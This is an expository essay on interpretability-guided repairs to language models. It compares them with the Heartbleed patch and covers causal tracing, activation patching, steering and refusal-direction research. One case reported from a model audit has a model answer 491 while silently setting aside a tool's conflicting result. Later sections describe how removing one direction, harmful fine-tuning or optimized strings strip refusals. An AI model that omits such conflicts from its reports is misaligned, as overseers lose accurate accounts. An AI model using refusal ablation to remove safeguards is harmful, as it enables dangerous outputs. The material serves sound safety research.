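# Fixing model behavior from the inside: how local and how checkable interpretability-guided interventions are

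## What a local, checkable fix to a trained model would be

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numerical weights. Programmers don't choose these weights; a training procedure adjusts them little by little until the network predicts text well. Further training turns the network into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. When the finished model misbehaves, for example by comparing two decimals incorrectly or explaining how to make a weapon, developers usually train it more, using examples of better answers or rewards for them. This method, called behavioral training, targets only the model's output, and nobody chooses in advance which weights will change.

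Interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, suggests another route. Researchers can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, look for the ones that seem responsible for a fault, and change those. An internal fix here means a correction whose target someone chose by examining the model's internals. Researchers hope to maintain models much as engineers maintain software. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) count "surgical" fixes among the most useful things the field could deliver. They intend them for fixing bugs and responding quickly to new failures, but concede that such fixes are not yet fully practical. A real software patch provides a standard for judging how close a given fix comes.

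### A small software patch

In April 2014, developers fixed Heartbleed, a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers used to encrypt their connections. The bug was in a minor function called the heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and the other echoes its contents to show that the connection is alive. The message includes the stated length of its contents. The old code copied back that many bytes without checking the stated length against the length of the message that had arrived. An attacker could therefore send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in the server's memory.

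The repair takes a few lines in each of two files, as the change record for Google's version of the library shows (BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*). A valid message has one byte for its type, two for the stated length of its contents, the contents, and 16 bytes of padding. The new code therefore drops a message if 1 + 2 + the stated length + 16 exceeds the length of the record received. A comment next to this check refers to section 4 of RFC 6520, the public standard for heartbeat messages, for the reason.

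The developers knew which lines were at fault. Anyone can trace what those lines affect by following the variables they set and the functions that use them. A written standard, separate from the program, defines correct behavior. Within days, Li (2014), in *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)*, tested a different library, GnuTLS, by sending a heartbeat whose stated length was one byte too large, and got a byte of padding back. No attacker could have exploited this, but it violated the standard, so Li could report it as an error without arguing about what the program should do.

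Ordinary software patches still fail fairly often. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues) reports that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of sampled fixes for bugs found after release in large operating systems were incorrect, and that developers who had never touched the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect ones. A fix can also break something that used to work, and repairing that can break something else. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues) traces such sequences through the Linux code. Some faults also have to be fixed in more than one place. *A Characterization Study of Repeated Bug Fixes* (Yue, Meng and Wang, 2017) examines cases where programmers had to make the same or nearly the same change at several locations, as developers did in two files to fix Heartbleed. The software patch is therefore a standard of checkability more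 than of success, because when a patch goes wrong, people can say where it went wrong and what counts as wrong.

### What a trained network lacks

A language model runs the same code, mostly matrix multiplication, whether its answer is right or wrong. The fault behind a wrong answer is in the weights, which have no names or comments to explain them, and no weight serves only one function.

Tracing the effect of a change is hard even in a tiny network. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with one input x and three internal units, one of which outputs x − 1 when that is positive and zero otherwise. Raising this unit's weight on x from 1 to 2 makes it output 2x − 1 when that is positive. This doubles the slope, which may be what the repairer wanted, but the unit also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, which changes the network's answer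 for inputs between those values, where the unit used to output zero. The same weight controls both the slope and the point where the unit switches on. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, and it makes a direct search for the right weights infeasible even in networks with very few units.

They get around it by rebuilding the network with two copies of the weights, one that determines which units are on and another that determines what the active units output. If the repairer changes a single layer of the second copy, the output varies linearly with the change, so a standard optimization method (linear programming) can find the smallest change to that layer that satisfies a given specification. The result comes with a proof that the specification is met. The method requires a mathematical specification, which is available for their examples, such as the rule that a collision-avoidance network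 must never tell an aircraft to turn toward an attacker within a certain distance. No such specification covers all possible texts for the requirement that an assistant be honest, or that it refuse dangerous requests and no others. Developers of language models instead use test sets, which cover only a sample of those texts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that tests on outputs can therefore confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. They add that two models that give identical answers may arrive at them by quite different computations, one of which will break on unfamiliar inputs.

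Behavioral training does not supply what is missing either. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that retraining can change a network in arbitrary ways and introduce new bugs, and that fine-tuning on a few known failures raises the risk that the network loses what it had learned before. This is a reason to look inside the network, because without a specification it would at least help to know which part one is changing.

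### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token position. This list is the residual stream. It starts out as a stored representation of the token, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the list and adds something to it. Write h for the list as it leaves one layer. The next layer performs two additions, which Barez and colleagues set out as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

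h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Because every step is an addition, the list at any depth equals the original token representation plus everything the layers have contributed so far. An intervention can therefore remove one contribution without changing the others made up to that point. Later layers then compute from the altered sum, so their contributions change too.

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron has two sets of weights. The first measures how well the residual stream matches a pattern, and a nonlinear function turns the match into a single number s, the neuron's activation. The second is a vector w, and the neuron adds s·w to the stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang,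 Zhang et al., 2026) calls the first set the key and the second the value.

A direction is a fixed pattern across many activations, written as a vector r and usually scaled to length 1. The dot product r·h (multiply matching entries and add the results) measures how much of the pattern is present in the activation vector h. A feature is one entry in a large dictionary of directions that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, learns so that it can rewrite activations as a sum of a few of them.

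Whether to look at neurons or directions depends partly on which part of the model is being studied. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get a model that behaves identically. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings and extends it to the residual stream. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a neuron is at least a natural candidate for a meaningful unit.

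### Why one neuron serves several concepts

If each neuron stood for one concept, changing a neuron would be the closest equivalent to editing a known line of code. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Usually a neuron responds to several concepts, which is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

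The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks trained to compress five properties of an input into two numbers and then recover them. When all five properties were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

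In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one property is present at strength 1, each neighbor appears to be present at about 0.31. The network still works because two properties rarely occur together and because the nonlinear function at the output can filter out some of the false signal. If the first property lies along the horizontal axis, a repair that sets the horizontal number to zero removes that property entirely, as intended, but the other four also lose part of their signal because each has a horizontal component. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which leave room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the overlap between any two can be much smaller, but there are also many more directions that can overlap.

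That account comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of it carries over to real models. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because other researchers have shown that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Under either explanation, changing a single neuron may have broad effects on the model's behavior, even though the change to the weights is local.

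### Three operations

Most internal fixes use one of three operations, or a variation on one.

The simplest intervention sets a neuron's activation s to zero. The neuron adds s·w to the residual stream, so setting s to 0 removes exactly that vector from the sum. Zhang and colleagues list similar interventions, such as multiplying s by a constant to strengthen or weaken it, or replacing s with its average over many inputs. Using the average is often more careful, because 0 is an unusual value for a neuron whose activation is normally around 3. Clamping forces the activation to a chosen value, which can be negative.

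Projecting out a direction does for a pattern what zeroing does for a neuron. With r of length 1,

h' = h − (r·h)r

Let h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the operation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing remains along r, since r·h' = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. But both coordinates have changed, and the second is now negative. If an unrelated concept lies along q = (1, 0), its reading falls from 2 to 0.8. In general, the reading along q changes by −(r·h)(r·q), which is zero only if q and r are perpendicular or h had nothing along r. Overlap between directions is therefore one way that an operation that leaves nothing along r can still cause side effects, meaning unintended changes in behavior.

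The projection guarantees that h' has no component along r, but h' may not resemble any state the model normally reaches. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), a study of how chat models decline requests, reports that the operation can make certain models produce nonsense, as happened with one model tested in the study.

The third operation adds a vector:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a direction associated with some behavior, and α, which may be negative, sets how strongly to push along it. This method is called steering. A common way to compute v is to take the average activations over prompts that bring out the behavior and subtract the average over prompts that do not. Steering adds the same αv whatever the input, whereas projection subtracts however much of r is present. The two can still agree on a single input: with v = r and α = −2, steering the example above also gives (0.8,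 −0.6). But on h = (−1, 2), where r·h = 1, projection subtracts one unit of r and leaves no component along r, while steering subtracts two units and leaves a component of −1.

All three can be applied while the model runs, without changing its weights. The operator adds a step to the computation, can adjust it between requests, and can remove it. The change can instead be stored in the weights, so that every copy of them includes it. Sometimes the two methods are equivalent. For example, setting a neuron's output vector w to zero in the file gives the same answers as zeroing its activation on every run. The difference then is who controls the change. A company can rely on a run-time step if it serves the model from its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights, because recipients can leave the step out.

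Some stored changes could not be reproduced by a simple run-time step. For example, an engineer can restrict further training to a chosen subset of weights, using one objective to change the target behavior and a second to penalize drift elsewhere. Direct editing of stored facts, which rewrites a small part of some MLP weights, is another such change. Comparing methods, Zhang and colleagues rate restricted training as stronger than run-time changes, with fewer side effects, but more resource-intensive. They add that all of this depends on choosing the right subset. Their ratings summarize a varied literature, and particular cases can easily show the opposite.

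### Four tests for a fix

Sotoudeh and Thakur set three tests for a repaired network. It should give correct outputs on the inputs it was known to get wrong, do the same on similar inputs, and behave as before on dissimilar ones. They also wanted the repair to be quick to compute. Orgad and colleagues, writing about interpretability in general, add a fourth test, faithfulness. The part of the model that an explanation identifies should be causally involved in the behavior, so that changing it has the predicted effect and little other effect.

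1. The fix corrects the target. On the inputs that exposed the fault, the model now does the right thing.
2. It leaves other behavior alone. Answers to unrelated inputs stay as they were, and so do the model's general abilities.
3. It covers the whole fault. Coverage is the share of the cases in which the fault occurs that the fix corrects, including cases that nobody had reported when the fix was made.
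4. It acts on the cause, and not merely on a convenient lever.

A fix can easily pass some of these tests and fail the rest. A model altered to answer every prompt with the same harmless sentence no longer gives dangerous advice on any prompt, but it is useless. A model that has memorized the right answers to ten reported sums passes the first two tests but may get an eleventh sum wrong. A server operator could have stopped the Heartbleed leak by discarding all heartbeat messages. That would have corrected the target and covered every attack, but it would also have removed a function that legitimate users might want. It would have failed the fourth test because the faulty length handling would remain, and the leak would return if someone switched heartbeats back on.

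The fourth test is the hardest to apply to trained networks. Adding or removing a direction may change a behavior reliably without showing that the model ordinarily produces the behavior through that direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds and projects out directions associated with refusal to see whether they matter to the behavior, but states that this is not meant to establish causal mediation. Barez and colleagues note that a direction that works may be only one of several internal structures representing the same concept. A fix aimed at one of them could leave the others in place, and would then fail the third test on inputs where the others produce the behavior. Even when researchers correctly identify a mechanism behind a behavior, changing it can give them poor control because other parts of the network also contribute.

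A fix that passes only the first three tests may be adequate for a product that ships next week. The fourth matters more when future inputs will differ from current ones, because evidence that a change reached the cause is a reason to expect it to hold on untested cases. Language models always face many such cases, and no formal specification defines the correct behavior for them.

Researchers disagree about how to get such a fix. Some would intervene directly on the model's internals, while others think training on behavior is still the better tool for most faults. A third group would change the model through training but use interpretability findings to decide what the training should target.

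## Finding the part of the model to change

Fixing a model from the inside requires choosing which part to change, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and far more possible directions. Researchers have several ways to narrow these down. The easier methods mostly show that a part of the model is active when the fault occurs, not that it causes the fault.

### Correlation, necessity and sufficiency

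Suppose a toy model refuses dangerous requests. It computes three internal numbers, A, B and C, each equal to 1 on a dangerous request and 0 on a harmless one. The model refuses whenever A + B is at least 1, and no later step uses C.

All three numbers correlate perfectly with refusal, so recording them can't distinguish A from C. An engineer has to change them and watch the answer. Changing C never affects the answer. Setting A to 1 during a harmless request causes a refusal, so A is sufficient. When A is set to 0 during a dangerous request, the model still refuses because B is still 1, so A is not necessary.

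If we raise the threshold from 1 to 2, the recordings look exactly the same, but A becomes necessary and is no longer sufficient. Removing A alone now stops the refusals, which it would not have done at a threshold of 1 because B was a backup. Real networks can have such backups, and later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, so an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the component had no role in the behavior.

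### Comparing average activations

The search that needs the least compute ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between two sets of inputs. The same differences, taken together as a vector, give the direction used for steering. The search only requires running the model once on each input.

Other rankings use activity on one kind of text. Zhang and colleagues describe researchers who scored sparse-autoencoder features by how strongly and how often they were active around words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and found features related to uncertainty and exploratory thinking. These rankings show only correlation. A later layer may cancel a large activation, and if the chosen inputs don't trigger the fault, the relevant parts stay inactive and don't appear in the ranking.

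Probes have a similar weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations, and it can succeed even if the model doesn't use that information. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions a pretrained model in which a linear probe could detect the moral framing of a text, although this information had no measurable effect on the model's moral verdicts.

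### Descriptions in ordinary language

To compare averages, a researcher must already have some idea of which inputs to contrast. When a fault is puzzling, it would help to read what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that researchers at Anthropic built for this.

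A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first takes a single activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second tries to reconstruct h from those paragraphs alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and the reconstruction, so it rewards descriptions that preserve information about the activation. This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by another Claude model; without this step, some early runs began producing garbled text. The finished autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

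Anthropic used the tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of that model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one such case, the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples.

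In another case, the model had to work out a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, which estimates from gradients how features affect an answer. The graph showed influence from both numbers, with more from the earlier 491.

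This check is needed because the descriptions contain many false details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the input text, which can be checked against the text itself. They had no known correct answers for claims about what the model was computing, and the model that writes the descriptions may infer things that the activation does not contain.

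Editing a description of a model's activations is a partial causal test. In one description, Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The method also takes a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For now, the method is probably most useful for generating hypotheses to test.

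### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution goes a step further than recording, because it estimates how much each part contributed to a particular output. Let z be a number that measures the behavior. For a sign error in mathematics, z could be the model's score for "−" minus its score for "+". Let e be one neuron's activation. The gradient ∂z/∂e measures how fast z changes as e changes, and the attribution is

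e · ∂z/∂e

If e = 3 and the gradient is 0.5, the attribution is 1.5, so setting the neuron to zero should lower z by about 1.5. One forward pass and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give this estimate for every neuron.

The estimate assumes that z changes at a constant rate as e falls to zero. Suppose instead that z rises one-for-one with e until e reaches 1 and then stays flat. At e = 3 the gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0, although removing the neuron would lower z by 1. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterward, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in e gives 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. This method requires a backward pass for each point sampled along the path. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal evidence from gradients as moderate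 and recommend confirming the leading candidates by direct intervention.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching is such an intervention. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. Causal tracing, a version for stored facts, works with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After random noise corrupts its representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one layer and token position and measures the recovery:

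tracing effect = p(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − p(Seattle, noise)

A large effect is evidence that restoring the state is sufficient to bring the answer back, given everything else in the noisy run. To test whether a state is necessary, researchers remove or replace it in the normal run and check whether the answer disappears.

Each test needs its own run, so tracing a ten-token prompt through the 28 layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, takes 280 runs. Testing neurons one by one would take far more. Researchers often restore several adjacent layers together, which makes the location less precise. The choice of inputs matters too, because patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs. A whole activation vector also carries much more than the concept of interest, so researchers have looked for ways to copy less of it.

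### Learned directions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find the part to copy. It takes pairs of inputs, a base and a source, that have different correct answers. It then adjusts a direction d until copying only the component along d from the source run into the base run makes the model produce the source's answer. Researchers have often taken a larger effect from this copying as a sign that they have isolated the concept more cleanly.

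DAS can produce suspiciously large effects. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, it typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole vector, even though the whole vector includes the part that DAS copies. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how this can happen.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of z, where z now measures how strongly the model favors the source's answer over the base's. For small changes, copying the whole vector changes z by w·Δ, while copying only the part along d, a vector of length 1, changes it by

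(w·d)(d·Δ)

The effects of the vector's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole vector, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest lowers z.

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying everything changes z by 1. If d points halfway between Δ and w, so that d is about (0.924, 0.383), then w·d = 1.307 and d·Δ = 0.924, and copying only along d changes z by their product, 1.207. The perpendicular direction contributes −0.207, so the total is still 1. The extra effect arises because copying along d also moves the second coordinate by 0.354. The model would not change that coordinate between these inputs, since it has the same value in both, but z depends on it.

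DAS finds such directions because it is usually trained with cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the source's answer. If that probability is 0.8 when the model reads the source input normally, reproducing that state exactly would leave a loss of 0.22. Training can lower the loss further by pushing the probability toward 1, so it favors directions that exaggerate the effect. If θ is the angle between Δ and w, and all pairs share the same w up to scale, one direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole vector. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the model's final state, which allows an effect about 3.3 times as large.

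They tested the explanation on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using 90 tasks. They began at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole vector has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the entire input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 T to 3.00 T across the models. They then replaced cross-entropy with a squared error aimed at T and trained again from the same starting directions. The new effects differed from T by a median of 3.0%. Since the network, data and starting points were the same, this is strong evidence that most of the excess comes from the objective.

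Earlier layers showed the same pattern. In the six smallest models, DAS beat whole-vector copying at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" moved the answer by 0.09 T, while the direction DAS learned moved it by 0.86 T. When the researchers held attention at its original values, the learned direction's effect dropped to 0.09 T, so it had worked mainly by changing how much later positions attended to the word. The difference of averages, which involves no training, usually had about the same effect as copying the whole vector.

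### The dispute over dormant pathways

If w in the example above were (0, 1), the inputs would differ only in the first coordinate, while z would depend only on the second. Copying the whole vector would leave z unchanged, but copying only along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes would change z by 0.5.

Makelov and colleagues had described this pattern in 2024 as an illusion in which the part that varies with the input activates a normally dormant pathway. In one of their experiments, according to Tanyel and Ayvaz, a learned direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, compared with −8% for the MLP's entire output. Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation, arguing that such effects can be meaningful and that a confirmed case would reveal latent causal structure in the network.

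Copying the whole vector can measure how much of the effect the network produces without help, but it can't settle what counts as an "illusion". A direction isn't necessarily unfaithful to the model's computation because its effect is much larger than the whole vector's. Makelov and colleagues validated another direction, in the residual stream, as faithful, and its effect was also larger than the whole vector's (140.7% against 123.6%).

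The distinction matters for repair work whichever side is right, because a fix that works through a dormant pathway could leave the usual source of the fault in place. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise this possibility for edits meant to make models safer but don't resolve it. They studied copying rather than ablation or steering, in models without instruction training.

Under a proposed check, researchers who report a learned effect first measure the effect of copying the whole vector at the same location, either alone or together with one other region of the same layer, whichever adds more. They then report the learned effect as a multiple of this reference and attribute any excess to the training objective. If the reference is not clearly above zero, they do not count the learned effect as evidence that the network uses that location. They always repeat the measurement with attention held fixed.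 For "cherished", the ratio is 8.5, and most of the excess runs through attention. The check takes at most five runs per pair of test inputs and no gradients, so it needs little compute compared with training the direction. It measures only the size of an effect, so a ratio near 1 does not prove that the direction represents the intended concept.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Even correctly locating a behavior inside a model may not show the best place to repair it. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They used causal tracing to find which layers carried each fact. They then replaced the fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, using ROME, a method that rewrites part of one MLP's weights. If tracing showed where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work best for the facts that tracing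 finds there.

A larger tracing effect at a layer did not predict more successful editing there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so its results alone left little variation for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to force the right answer out of the same noisy input that tracing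 uses, which nobody needs to do in practice. It also added little when they scored the edits on paraphrases of the prompt and on related facts that should have stayed the same.

Their tentative explanation is that information about a fact builds up over many layers as each adds to the residual stream, and a strong enough change at one layer may override what the others contribute. Tracing finds where the information is, which is not necessarily where a change will be most effective. A successful edit at one layer, a common way to validate a localization, is also weak evidence that the fact was stored there if edits at other layers work just as well.

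The experiments covered short English statements of fact, two older models and edits to whole layers, so the result may not hold for refusal, arithmetic or single neurons. An engineer with good evidence for a location should still try the edit there and at a few other places, and compare what each edit changes.

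## Removing a single direction, as with refusal

Causal tracing gave researchers little help in choosing where to edit a fact, but a much simpler search led to an edit with a very large effect on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found one direction in the residual stream by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they projected this direction out, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B was asked for three health benefits of yoga and replied that the information could be dangerous.

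Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B reduced the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. The share that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. That 15% is higher than the 1% because a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. For example, when asked how to make a bomb, the edited Gemma 7B gave something close to a recipe for a bath bomb.

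Developers train models to refuse requests on many topics, from malware to harassment, yet all of these refusals can depend on one dimension out of thousands. Removing that dimension is a small edit only in the sense that it is a single dimension. The edit affects what every layer can contribute to the residual stream, so it is less confined than a software patch to two files.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusals from Llama-3 8B just as thoroughly. To compare the damage, Arditi and colleagues measured each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicted the original model's own answers to ordinary requests. The loss was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after projection, 0.273 after fine-tuning and 0.441 after subtracting a fixed vector instead. Fine-tuning did better than projection on one of two other collections of text, possibly because the answers used for fine-tuning resembled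 that text.

### What else changed

Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed by less than a point, with two exceptions among the 13 models. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, and lost 2 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

TruthfulQA scores, which come from questions that invite common misconceptions, fell for all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the premise, while the edited model offered reasons why a government might hide the truth. The direction therefore seems to contribute to more than refusal.

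Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, saw the opposite effect when they strengthened refusal. In one test, Llama-2 7B's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to 64.6, and its replies became more conservative. The benchmark probably measures caution as well as knowledge, so the models with refusal removed may not have forgotten any facts. But it is still a side effect if a model gives a user a rationale for a conspiracy theory instead of a correction.

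Some of this damage came from the choice of direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to control refusal while penalizing changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. On Gemma 2 9B, removing the direction computed from averages lowered TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained one lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the trained directions reduced the loss by about 40% on average, but every model's score still fell. Arditi and colleagues had screened out directions that greatly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, so the small side effects they measured partly reflect that selection.

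### A switch without the policy

These results don't show that the direction contains the rules for when to refuse. Suppose a toy model computes a danger score g for each request, adds g·r to the residual stream, and refuses whenever the component along r is above 1. "How do I kill someone?" scores 3, "How do I kill a Python process?" scores 1.5, and a question about yoga scores 0.1, so the model refuses the first two. Removing r would make it answer all three, and adding 2r would make it refuse all three, whatever rule produced the scores.

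In the toy model, the fault is in that rule, which should give the Python question a score below 1. Removing r makes the model answer the Python question, but it also makes the model answer the question about killing someone. This repair has the same flaw as discarding every heartbeat message to stop Heartbleed.

Arditi and colleagues also looked at four models before chat training, when the models continued text and did not refuse anything. Harmful requests already produced high values along the direction, and harmless ones produced low values, so chat training seems to have attached refusal to a representation that already existed. In Qwen 1.8B, they also examined the attention heads that write most strongly to the direction. These heads normally attend to the user's request. When a nonsense string that defeats refusal followed the request, they attended to the string instead, and their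 contribution to the direction fell. This suggests that these heads carry information about the request to the direction, although the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

The edited Llama-2 7B also still refused many harmful requests when given its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that includes avoiding harmful content. On a set of 159 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers to 79.9% without that prompt and 22.6% with it. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit left intact the model's ability to follow instructions, including instructions to be safe. If so, the direction is necessary for the refusals that training instilled, but not for all refusals.

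### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the step before refusal in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the end of the user's text with activations a few formatting tokens later, just before the reply begins. At the end of the user's text, activations clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused were therefore close to other harmless requests at the first position and to refused harmful requests at the second.

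The researchers computed a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

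To separate the roles of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. The second is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't, because refusals also typically begin with "No", so a push toward refusing could produce that word even if the classification had changed. A question whose answer for harmless requests didn't sound like a refusal would test this better.

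In separate fine-tuning tests, a model trained on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests began to accept new ones, but its internal measure of harmfulness at the end of the user's text hardly changed. Some methods of tricking models into answering also lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, though persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both.

A model that wrongly refuses a harmless request may already contain the information it needs to answer correctly. Zhao and colleagues used only the signal at the end of the user's text and correctly classified 100% of the wrongly refused harmless requests on Llama-2, 91.6% on Qwen2 and 78.5% on Llama-3. The signal was less reliable for harmful requests that the models had wrongly accepted, identifying 93.9% on Llama-2 but only 59.3% on Llama-3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. A repair that made refusal depend entirely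 on this signal would still let many of those requests through.

### More than one direction

More than one direction can control refusal, so a repair may have more than one target to consider. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal. Mixtures of those directions with positive weights generally controlled it too. The effect became less reliable as the researchers added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

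Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because removing one early in the network can change how strongly another appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that barely affected each other in this way at any layer. They found several, each with a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, however, removing four or more together suppressed refusal more than removing the direction computed from averages.

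The researchers found these directions by training, so some might work through dormant pathways. As a partial check, they trained strings of text to suppress one of the new directions. The strings reduced it and defeated refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore influence the direction, but because the researchers optimized the strings to suppress it, the result doesn't show how much the direction contributes to refusals of ordinary requests.

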